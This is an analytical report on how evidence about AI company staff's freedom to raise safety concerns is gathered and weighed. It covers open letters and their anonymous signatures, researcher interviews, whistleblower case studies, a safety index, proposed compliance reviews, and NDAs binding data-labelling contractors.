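- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, through a process that is "verifiably anonymous".
- **Open criticism.** They could also raise these concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
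- **No retaliation as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for companies, because it would sometimes let an employee break a confidentiality agreement without punishment. The second is also quite demanding because of the word "verifiably". An employee would need some way to check that the channel cannot identify them, beyond the company's promise.

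OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. Altman sat on the committee, so it was not the independent organisation the signatories wanted. Lawmakers have since taken up some of the demands, notably in Senator Grassley's bill.

Casey Newton complained in Platformer that the signatories offered few details. Their confidentiality agreements only partly explain this lack of detail. The agreements could have stopped them from describing an unpublished safety test, but former employees without a non-disparagement clause could still have criticised the companies' public conduct in detail.

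Specific allegations would also have made a joint letter harder to sign. Each added incident would have ruled out employees who didn't know it to be true, and the details could have helped OpenAI identify anonymous signatories. A letter about principles avoids both problems but gives readers little to investigate.

### *Pacing the Frontier*, with chief scientists on the list

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. It says that AI systems may soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Korbak and colleagues credit the term "pacing" to Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

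Employees could sign this letter more comfortably than the earlier two because it asked nothing of their employers. It also did not call for an immediate slowdown. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes much of the letter's success to that wording, which let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed by name. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

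*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's launch-day copy of the list, contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 signed by name and 267 (about 24%) signed anonymously. The total later passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, so the anonymous share may have changed.

It is less clear how the organisers verified the signatories. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the 1,134 as verified employees, but that is much weaker evidence than a description of the method would be. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

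Some signatures also fall between named and anonymous. One OpenAI employee appears as "Roon", a well-known online pseudonym. Roon wrote that they had signed with their real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. A few others appear under a single name, such as "Jun" at Google, which would be hard for an outsider to trace.

Signing anonymously protects employees of large companies better than employees of small ones. Sixty-seven anonymous signatories worked at Google, where an investigator would have tens of thousands of people to consider. Mistral, Imbue and humans& had one each. When a small start-up has only one anonymous signatory, colleagues have few people to suspect and probably know most of them.

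### Anonymous shares by employer

Counting the entries on the launch-day list gives a different anonymous share for each company:

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share | The company's public position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | Did not take a side |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Chief executive opposed |
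| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | Various |

The signatures are weak evidence that a company's endorsement makes employees feel safe. At the two companies that endorsed the letter, 22% of signatories were anonymous, compared with 31% at Google and Meta together, but Google accounts for the whole difference. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted his opposition to such ideas on the day the letter came out, according to 虎嗅网, but Meta's signatories were no more likely to hide their names than OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff were more likely to sign anonymously than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed.

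The timing does not fit well either. Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question* cites a Bloomberg report that employees were already circulating the petition at OpenAI and Anthropic before it became public, so most of the people on the launch-day list had probably decided how to sign before either company endorsed it. They may have guessed which way their employer leaned. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow down, and Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both called for an international watchdog. But Hassabis's call gave Google's staff some reason to feel safe too.

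Google's figure of 35% is still unusual, and the gap between it and OpenAI's 18% is too large to be explained by a few people's choices. Meta, by contrast, would have matched Anthropic if four more of its 62 signatories had withheld their names. Google told Bloomberg that it was committed to developing AI safely but did not indicate whether it objected to staff signing, and people may be more careful when they do not know what their employer thinks. The petition may also have reached a different mix of people at Google, where colleagues were sharing it at DeepMind as well. The list does not contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

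Even a perfect count of anonymous signatures would be a poor measure of fear, because it leaves out everyone who was too afraid to sign. For example, two companies might each have 100 employees who agree with a letter. At the first, where staff are relaxed, 60 sign by name, 30 sign anonymously and ten don't bother, so a third of the signatories are anonymous. At the second, eight sign by name, two sign anonymously and 90 are too frightened to sign. Only 20% of its signatories are anonymous, so a reader comparing the two lists would think its staff were more confident.

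People also withhold their names for reasons that have nothing to do with their employer. Some dislike publicity or expect abuse online. Someone who sells software to the government may not want customers to find their name on a petition. Others take a real risk by signing their names. Sofia Liguori, who later revealed the lifetime ban on criticism in her Google DeepMind contract, signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name while she still worked there. Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried in a signed comment that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

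The anonymous share of signatories was 46% on *A Right to Warn* and roughly half on *We Will Not Be Divided* in its early days, but 24% on *Pacing the Frontier*. The first two letters made demands of the signatories' own employers, which may be why more people hid their names. But other differences between the letters could also explain the gap. *Pacing the Frontier* had famous executives at the top of its list, and a much larger share of its signatories came from Anthropic. No current Anthropic employees had signed the other two letters.

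The share of signatories who are anonymous does not measure how many were afraid to be named if the organisers decide for everyone whether to publish names. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a warning about Amazon's AI plans from staff whose names the organisers did not publish, but the missing names do not show that every signatory was afraid.

A change in the share of anonymous signatories at a single company would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI's staff signed a similar letter today and 40% of the signatories withheld their names, while the share at Anthropic and Google stayed about the same. That would be fairly good evidence that the dismissals of October 2026 had frightened people, provided the organisers recruited in the same way. Organisers could also ask anonymous signatories to pick their reason for withholding their names from a short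 list, and publish the totals before deleting the names.

### What a signature commits someone to

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* accepted the same text but wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause. Some of the 70 public comments on the launch-day list are consistent with this. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, thought that controlling the pace of AI without proper care could do more harm than good, but signed because careful planning would be better than improvising in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". But David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon, and Elizabeth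 Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's current course "insane and suicidal".

Readers know about this range only because these people commented under their own names. Nobody can tell whether the 267 anonymous signatories were closer to Sawyer or to Clyde. They may have withheld their names because they were more worried than the named signatories, or because they were lukewarm supporters who did not care enough to be listed.

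Several signatories saw the statement's purpose as showing how many people agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This means employees would know that many colleagues agreed with them and that those colleagues knew it too. Anonymous signatures can help create this common knowledge if people trust the organisers. They help much less with conversations at work, because an employee who wants to raise the subject with their team still does not know which teammates signed.

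### The people who never sign

Most employees signed none of these letters. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. On the evening the letter launched, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three combined. The Google DeepMind figure is the least reliable because some Google signatories worked elsewhere in the company, including in its cloud business.

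Only some of the other 96% opposed the petition. Some had never seen it, since it passed between colleagues before it became public and so probably first reached people who knew the organisers or their friends. Others dislike petitions or thought this one too weak to sign. 虎嗅网 reports that some people in the industry suspect the leading companies wanted new rules to protect their position, and an employee who shared that suspicion would have had a good reason not to sign.

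Some employees may also agree with a letter but be too afraid to sign it, even anonymously. Verification deters them because they must send their name and proof of employment to a stranger and trust that person to delete both by the next day. An engineer whose visa depends on their job might reasonably decide that adding one name to a list of a thousand is not worth that risk. Organisers can't count these people, because without proof of employment they would have no way to keep out impostors.

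thezvi observed that senior people were much more likely than others to have signed the letter, so the list is a poor guide to the views of junior staff. thezvi also noted the conspicuous absence of xAI, a major developer that is now part of SpaceX. Its staff may have had less sympathy with the letter, no colleague to pass it on, or more to fear from signing. In September Zuckerberg moved Meta further from a coordinated slowdown, saying that each company should make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta employees who were undecided in July then had a clearer reason to keep quiet, but a signature list does not record decisions not to sign.

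## Interviews, surveys and case studies by researchers

Researchers can put the same questions to critics and contented workers and compare the answers of different groups, whereas an open letter shows how many people agree with wording that someone else chose. To do this, researchers have to persuade people bound by confidentiality agreements to talk, and then publish the answers without revealing who gave them.

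### Recruiting and protecting participants

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had done so before, and the other 14 came from universities, nonprofits and other companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered the prospect of AI systems doing AI research and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace.

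Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed, or about one in seven. They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier participants. Personal introductions help because an engineer has little reason to answer a stranger's email about unreleased AI. But a participant who recommends a colleague can guess that the colleague took part. People also tend to recommend those who think like them, which the researchers tried to counter by asking for people who might disagree.

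Employers may also object to recruitment. The cease-and-desist letter that one AI company sent to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) followed a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Before the first question, the interviewer explained that participants could skip any question, were speaking for themselves, not their employer, and had 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers. These terms did not release anyone from a confidentiality agreement.

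The authors then replaced names with pseudonyms and employers with general descriptions. All seven current company researchers appear in the paper as a "Research Scientist" at a "Frontier AI Company", so readers cannot tell an OpenAI employee from one at Meta. Participants could also review their quotations before publication. This helps protect them, because they may notice that their whole team would recognise a harmless-looking phrase, but it also lets a nervous participant remove the most interesting sentence.

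In at least one apparent slip, the paper's appendix names a student's university, although the authors had said that they generalised affiliations. The student may have agreed to this, since participants could ask to be identified. The same mistake could be much more serious for a company employee. The authors also recorded the interviews on Google Meet, so any participants who still worked at Google DeepMind were talking over their own employer's software. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the calls, but a study of misconduct at Google would need a different tool.

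### Finding one person in a team of 40

Removing a name is often not enough. Suppose a paper quotes "a senior research engineer from Brazil" and readers can work out which team the person belongs to. The team has 40 members:

| Published detail | Team members it fits |
|---|---|
| Research engineer | 12 |
| Senior | 10 |
| Brazilian | 3 |

Each trait alone fits at least three people, but all three together probably fit only the speaker. If the traits are unrelated, the chance that a given colleague shares all three is 11/39 × 9/39 × 2/39, or about 0.3%. The chance that at least one of the 39 colleagues does is about one in eight.

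The researchers could write "an engineer" instead, which would fit at least 12 people. But if the study found that foreign staff were the most afraid to speak because their visas depended on their jobs, the researchers could not report this without mentioning nationality. As a compromise, they could describe a group, such as "four of nine participants on work visas", which preserves the finding without attaching a nationality to any quotation.

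Quotations can also identify people. Field and colleagues label each quotation with a participant number, which lets readers see that the quotations do not all come from one or two participants. The numbers also let a participant's coworkers collect all the quotations from that person and look for a familiar combination of opinions.

Companies have better tools than outsiders do for tracing anonymous statements to employees. AIWI summarises a February 2026 report from unnamed insiders that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and find out which employees had access to the leaked information. A tool like that could just as easily search for a distinctive phrase from an academic paper.

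### What the company researchers said

Twenty of the 25 participants said the automation of AI research was one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path towards it, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Participants at frontier companies also said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their companies encouraged this. One was impressed that company leaders raised worries about it themselves. Another said that academics, by contrast, feared losing funding if they talked about the subject. Reporters seldom hear from contented staff like these. Their accounts suggest that people inside AI companies may discuss at least this one alarming topic with each other more freely than academics do.

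None of the study's 14 main questions asked about confidentiality agreements, retaliation or permission to publish, so the lack of complaints about them is very weak evidence that participants can talk freely to the public. The people most worried about their contracts were also probably less likely to accept the invitation to take part.

Seven current employees are too few to estimate what percentage of the industry holds a given view. Replacing one of them with a colleague who disagreed could have changed the result by about 14 percentage points. The researchers don't claim to have measured a consensus and say they wanted to record the reasoning behind people's views.

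### Which claims a reader can check

A newspaper can report that managers blocked a particular paper in June, but an academic who hears the same story may have to write only that "some participants described obstacles to publishing", because the month and the paper's subject would identify its author. The claim is then too vague for the company to deny or for anyone else to confirm.

It can also be impossible for readers to check how answers were counted. Field and colleagues state in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In their detailed results, 20 participants clearly addressed the question, of whom ten expected companies to keep such models internal, six gave mixed answers and four expected public release. The two counts may reflect slightly different questions. A reader would need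 the transcripts to be sure, and the researchers told participants that they would delete them once the research was complete.

One author sorted the interviews into themes alone, so the choices couldn't be compared with a second person's. For the charts, the authors had Claude classify each participant's position from an anonymised transcript. They published an example of the instructions, but outsiders can't check Claude's classifications without the transcripts.

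Readers of these studies learn how many people declined or did not reply, what the interviewer asked, and how many participants did not share a view. Press reports usually leave this information out. For example, a newspaper that quotes four worried engineers rarely mentions how many of the engineers it spoke to were not worried.

Forecasts are easier to check than testimony about a workplace, because later events can confirm them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes AI companies increasingly using highly capable models internally for research. This fits what many participants expected, but it does not show that companies will permanently withhold their best models from the public.

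### Thirty known whistleblowers

Case studies based on public sources avoid the problem of deleted transcripts. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) examined people who had blown the whistle in other industries. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

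The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Some of the results are:

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The authors give ranges because they had evidence of retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases and evidently could not settle three others. The share is therefore 57% (17 out of 30) if none of those three suffered retaliation, and 67% (20 out of 30) if all of them did. The ranges are more informative than single figures would be. The authors also released their dataset with the evidence for each judgement about motive, so a sceptical reader can check the cases one by one.

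Moral motives and grudges were both common, so some people must have had both. A company therefore cannot prove that a whistleblower was insincere just by showing that the person was angry about a promotion.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. This shift would make sense if internal reports led to no action. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

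#### Why the famous cases mislead

Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded. Because it leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, as well as those whom everyone ignored, they cannot show which circumstances lead people to speak or make a report succeed.

Selecting notable cases distorts the figure for anonymity most. In a hypothetical example, 100 people blow the whistle, half of them anonymously. A list of notable cases includes ten of the 50 named people but only one of the 50 anonymous ones, because newspapers prefer stories about people they can name. Anonymous cases then make up 9% of the list, although they are half of the total. The researchers think the 13% in their sample is probably far from typical.

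The retaliation figure could be too high or too low. A dramatic firing helps make a case famous, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. But some people give up after early threats, and their cases don't appear on any list.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to AI companies. The typical organisation in the sample had around 38,000 employees, several times as many as OpenAI, and 43% of the cases involved governments. All the cases happened before ChatGPT existed. Beri and Baker suggest that whistleblowers at AI companies have more to lose, since they may give up very well-paid careers in a small, close-knit industry. They recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure, and pay rewards. The recommendation on rewards relies mainly on other research, because only four people in the sample had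 used a procedure that could have paid them.

#### A collection from AI and technology companies

For a collection published in 2026, AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and included 22. Six concern named people, and 16 concern insiders who spoke anonymously through journalists. The named people include Daniel Kokotajlo, who put about $2 million at risk, by AIWI's estimate, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Timnit Gebru, who was forced out of Google after a dispute over a research paper.

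Anonymous cases make up 73% of AIWI's collection, compared with 13% of Beri and Baker's. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of whistleblowers who want anonymity, because AIWI looked for recent stories that relied on unnamed insiders, while Beri and Baker looked at lists of famous people.

AIWI reports that all six named people tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed in every case. These cases don't show that speaking up always works, because a collection of notable cases is likely to leave out people who achieved nothing, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

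The 16 anonymous cases come from news stories, including the reports about OpenAI's economic research and Meta's benchmark results, so treating a case and its source story as separate evidence would count the same insiders twice. Retelling can also make a claim sound more certain. According to AIWI, OpenAI's exit agreement "had already bound" over 500 former employees, but the forum post it cites said only that over 500 people *might* have signed.

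### Do staff know and trust their reporting channels?

No one is publicly known to have asked a representative sample of staff at each AI company what they are barred from saying in public, which would be the best way to find out.

AIWI reports on its campaign page *AI Companies* that it interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. One person who answered its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training, which would discourage anyone from attending.

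These accounts are plausible, but AIWI gives no sample size, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or 60 out of 100. The group was also campaigning for companies to publish their policies, and people who distrust their employer's procedures have more reason to talk to such a group. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered an earlier report, commissioned by the US government, that described significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. It likewise shows that some workers were worried, but not what share of them.

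AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core section takes five minutes and an optional one takes ten. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, and which channels they would use. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer's name. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results or response numbers are public.

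The hard part is checking that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. AIWI plans to recruit through channels it considers verified and to ask minor questions only an insider should be able to answer. It also plans to look for odd patterns in how people complete the survey and to remove contradictory responses. These checks should catch casual impostors, but a recent former employee could pass them all, as could someone whose friend at OpenAI shares inside information.

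A few impostors can distort a survey's results. If 150 real employees respond and 45 of them distrust their reporting channel, the true figure is 30%. If 20 activists posing as employees also respond, and all claim to distrust it, the result rises to 65 out of 170, or 38%.

AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but its answers to common questions mention monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The group may mean that it records nothing that could identify a person, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the survey would want it to say so explicitly.

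An older survey technique protects respondents even from the survey's organisers. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, then answers "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands heads, or answers honestly if it lands tails. A "yes" to "Are you afraid to report a safety problem?" then reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so an estimated 20% are afraid. With 100 respondents, this estimate could easily be wrong by almost 20 points, so the method would work better across a whole company than in one small team.

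### Scores for policy and culture

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. Three of its measures cover whistleblowing: how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can use it safely in practice. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades.

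As one part of its assessment of policy quality, the index awards points for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protection for someone who reports that the company broke its own safety framework. The governance grade in the table below covers all three whistleblowing measures and the company's legal structure.

| Company | Points for AI-specific provisions | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|
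| Anthropic | 10 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C- |
| Meta | 8 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 6 | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | D- |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | F |

OpenAI received no points in the index for protecting reports to outside safety bodies and regulators about AI risks, even though its published policy says personnel are always free to report concerns to an outside authority. The index may have given points only for a provision that specifically named AI risks or AI safety bodies.

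A score of zero can also mean that a policy is secret. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it often cannot separate poor disclosure from poor practice. EU law requires employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, so staff at Mistral, a French company, probably have one. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, which had 16 questions on whistleblowing policy. Those answers came from the companies, not their workers.

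The points are a poor guide to how safe employees are. Meta, for example, scored well for AI-specific provisions, but an arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute concluded that Meta's enforcement of her non-disparagement agreement undermined a reasonable written policy.

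The index's suggested benchmark for a healthy reporting culture is that at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymised survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that there has been no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The evidence it lists for the nine companies contains no such survey, so the graders had to work from lawsuits, dismissals and news reports.

The index also treats a lack of leaks as a good sign, because it may mean that the company deals with problems internally. But a company that frightens its staff into silence would also have few leaks. The institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which could have many explanations.

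Some of the index's evidence is out of date, because the institute finished collecting it before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and before Sofia Liguori revealed the lifetime ban on criticism in her Google DeepMind contract. The index is also not fully independent of the other research. AIWI supported its work on policy quality, and David Krueger, who helped write the interview study, sat on its panel.

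### Staff who censor themselves before reviewers

An outside reviewer with access to a company could check more than an academic who interviews people from a distance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent firms check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. Interviews with staff would help reviewers learn how those rules work day to day, including unwritten habits.

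Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back or change what they tell a reviewer. Employees may fear managers or colleagues, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or think that nothing will improve. Money can also make them less candid. The researchers cite an experiment in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and staff who own equity share a reward whenever a successful release raises the company's value. A review also poses a legal risk to the company, because evidence that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it.

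Most of this evidence comes from auditing and other workplaces, so the size of the problem at AI companies is unknown. Some audit research is somewhat encouraging. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

The proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, protection against retaliation, and a clear statement from management of what employees may tell the reviewer under their confidentiality agreements. Another is private interviews that are "credibly anonymous", which means employees need more than a manager's assurance to believe that nobody will find out.

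If a reviewer interviewed only the two people in the invented team of 40 who asked to talk, any criticism in the report would expose both of them. The reviewer could instead interview all 40 for half an hour each, away from the office and the company's software. The company would then know that everyone had talked, but not who had complained. The reviewer could also report only complaints that several people made or a document supported. The interviews would take 20 hours of staff time, and the only witness to an event would still be hard to protect.

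OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, in which Apollo works from a list of approved employees, falls well short of this. Charnock and colleagues describe another approach, in which METR asked Anthropic written and spoken questions about the risks of its models. A company's answers to an evaluator can be very informative, but they are not the same as what an employee might say in private.

Homewood and colleagues suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches, but this remedy could discourage employees from mentioning breaches. If the whole team loses its bonus when a reviewer finds a breach, an employee who mentions one costs every colleague money. A bonus for reporting problems early would avoid this.

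Publishing the results involves a similar trade-off. Homewood and colleagues think staff and managers may cooperate more if the results stay private, but then the public gets no assurance. A company could publish a summary and give regulators the details.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose interviewing staff to check whether companies and governments are obeying an international agreement. An inspector might ask ten engineers separately what a data centre was doing in March and compare their answers. They like the method because it is fairly simple, has precedents and needs no new hardware. Its main weakness is that people involved in a violation may lie convincingly. Better lie detection might help, but they warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews would therefore work better against violations that need many people's cooperation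 than against those known only to a few loyal people.

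## Contractors and data workers

Thousands of data workers help build AI models without being on an AI company's staff. Research on them often includes content moderators, who review social media posts and remove harmful ones, because some suppliers do both kinds of work and both involve strict secrecy. Much of the testimony is therefore about Facebook or TikTok rather than language models.

### From the AI company to the worker

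*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written by Silva for the Dutch research group SOMO, used public sources to find that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of data work. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The real numbers may well be higher. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which suppliers they had used to develop their models.

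Some suppliers are outsourcing firms with offices and a payroll, such as Sama, an American company that did much of its work in Nairobi. Others are online platforms, such as Scale AI's Remotasks, which pays independent contractors by the task. Several companies may operate between the worker and the client. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a map by a moderators' union and a Swiss nonprofit traces data work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

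Suppose Grace labels images for a supplier in Nairobi. The supplier pays her, has her sign its NDA and handles her complaints. Her screen shows instructions and perhaps a project code name. If nobody tells her who the client is, she cannot warn the client about a problem, and a reporter who interviews her cannot say whose model she worked on.

Clients have some influence over these NDAs. Amazon recommends data-work suppliers to its cloud customers and, according to Silva, checks whether the suppliers' employees sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon checks labour conditions in the same process. Amazon replied that its general standards, which require safe working conditions, apply to all its suppliers.

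Grace has no equity to lose, but her supplier can punish her more quickly. Bonuses can be up to 70% of a data worker's pay, according to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of research by the human rights organisation Equidem. A platform can also close a worker's account. Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024, according to a former worker in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own industry.

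Outsourcing firms can put workers "on the bench", suspending them without pay while expecting them to remain available. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), one former moderator describes months on the bench, and another says the firm never called her back. Software scored their speed and accuracy, and they had little opportunity to appeal. A worker benched after speaking to a reporter may therefore never find out whether the interview was the reason.

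### What the agreements forbid

*How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) describes agreements that bar data workers from discussing their jobs even with relatives and therapists. Both writers work with Equidem, and Bhattacharjee leads its research. They rely on workers' accounts and do not quote a contract, so it is unclear how much of this the agreements forbid and how much frightened workers assume.

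Onyango, a young Kenyan who labelled data for Meta and OpenAI through a subcontractor, told Equidem, "I cannot share anything with my family." A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) had nightmares about the material but feared that discussing it in therapy would breach the NDA. A judge might well disagree, but someone earning a few dollars an hour is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out, so fear can keep workers silent whatever the agreement says.

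The secrecy extends to richer countries. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies online labour, told a reporter that European content moderators' contracts were "NDAs disguised as work contracts". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted the reporter's article.

An agreement that covers everything about a project would cover several things that deserve different treatment:

- **The material itself.** A worker may see a stranger's face, bedroom or bank card. Keeping this confidential protects the stranger, and few critics would object.
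- **The client and its instructions.** Rivals could learn a lot from these. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google cut ties with the supplier, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy and data.
- **Pay, hours and injuries.** Neither privacy nor competition gives a good reason to hide these. Many platform workers are independent contractors, though, so US labour law does not protect them when they discuss these things.

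Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee propose limiting NDAs to proprietary data. This would let Grace tell her sister what she earns and why she sleeps badly. Some cases would still be hard, because a moderator cannot fully explain an injury without describing the material that caused it. A rule against identifying people in the material would protect their privacy while letting Grace say she had watched a murder.

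Contract terms that don't mention speech can also keep information from the public. According to Silva, Intercept Brasil reported in 2024 that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. Lawsuits are one of the main ways that suppliers' internal documents become public, and few data workers could afford to sue alone.

### The people who refused to be interviewed

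Equidem approached hundreds of data workers in Kenya, Colombia, Ghana and the Philippines. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee give the number of refusals for two of these countries, which can be set beside the response to Field and colleagues' interview study of AI researchers:

| Group | Approached | Did not take part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers in Colombia | 105 | 75 | 71% |
| Data workers in Kenya | 110 | 68 | 62% |
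| AI researchers | 182 | 157 | 86% |

A high refusal rate is not enough to prove that NDAs silence people, because busy people often decline interviews. Of the AI researchers invited, 86% declined or did not reply, a higher share than among the data workers, but that does not mean they were all afraid. The comparison is rough, since many of the researchers may just not have answered an email.

The better evidence comes from organisers and union leaders, who blamed the NDAs when Equidem asked why so many workers had refused. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said that many workers arrive "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". He probably knows far more of these workers than any outside researcher does. But frightened workers are also the most likely to visit an association like his, and the people who refused Equidem did not give this reason themselves.

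To estimate the effect of the NDAs, researchers would need to know how many similar workers refuse without having signed one. If half would refuse anyway, the NDAs might account for about 21 percentage points of Colombia's 71% refusal rate. Equidem could approach staff at ordinary call centres in Bogotá for comparison, or hand out a card with five possible reasons to tick whenever someone refuses.

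### What Equidem's interviewees said

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 workers, including 42 who worked for suppliers of Meta, 24 for suppliers of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and 17 for suppliers of OpenAI. According to Altiorem, the interviews took place from August to October 2024. Equidem gave every worker a pseudonym to protect them from retaliation. Because only 17 worked for OpenAI's suppliers, the study is a much better source on conditions in the industry than on any frontier AI company.

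Interviewees described psychological harm, unpaid work and retaliation against people who tried to organise. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee count more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm and "another 76 workers" with physical symptoms, and add that these are only the workers who felt safe enough to speak. The two groups must overlap, because together they exceed the 113 workers interviewed. The total number of injured workers is surely higher than the number Equidem met, but the injury rate among all workers could be higher or lower than among those interviewed, since badly hurt people may be either keener to talk or less able to.

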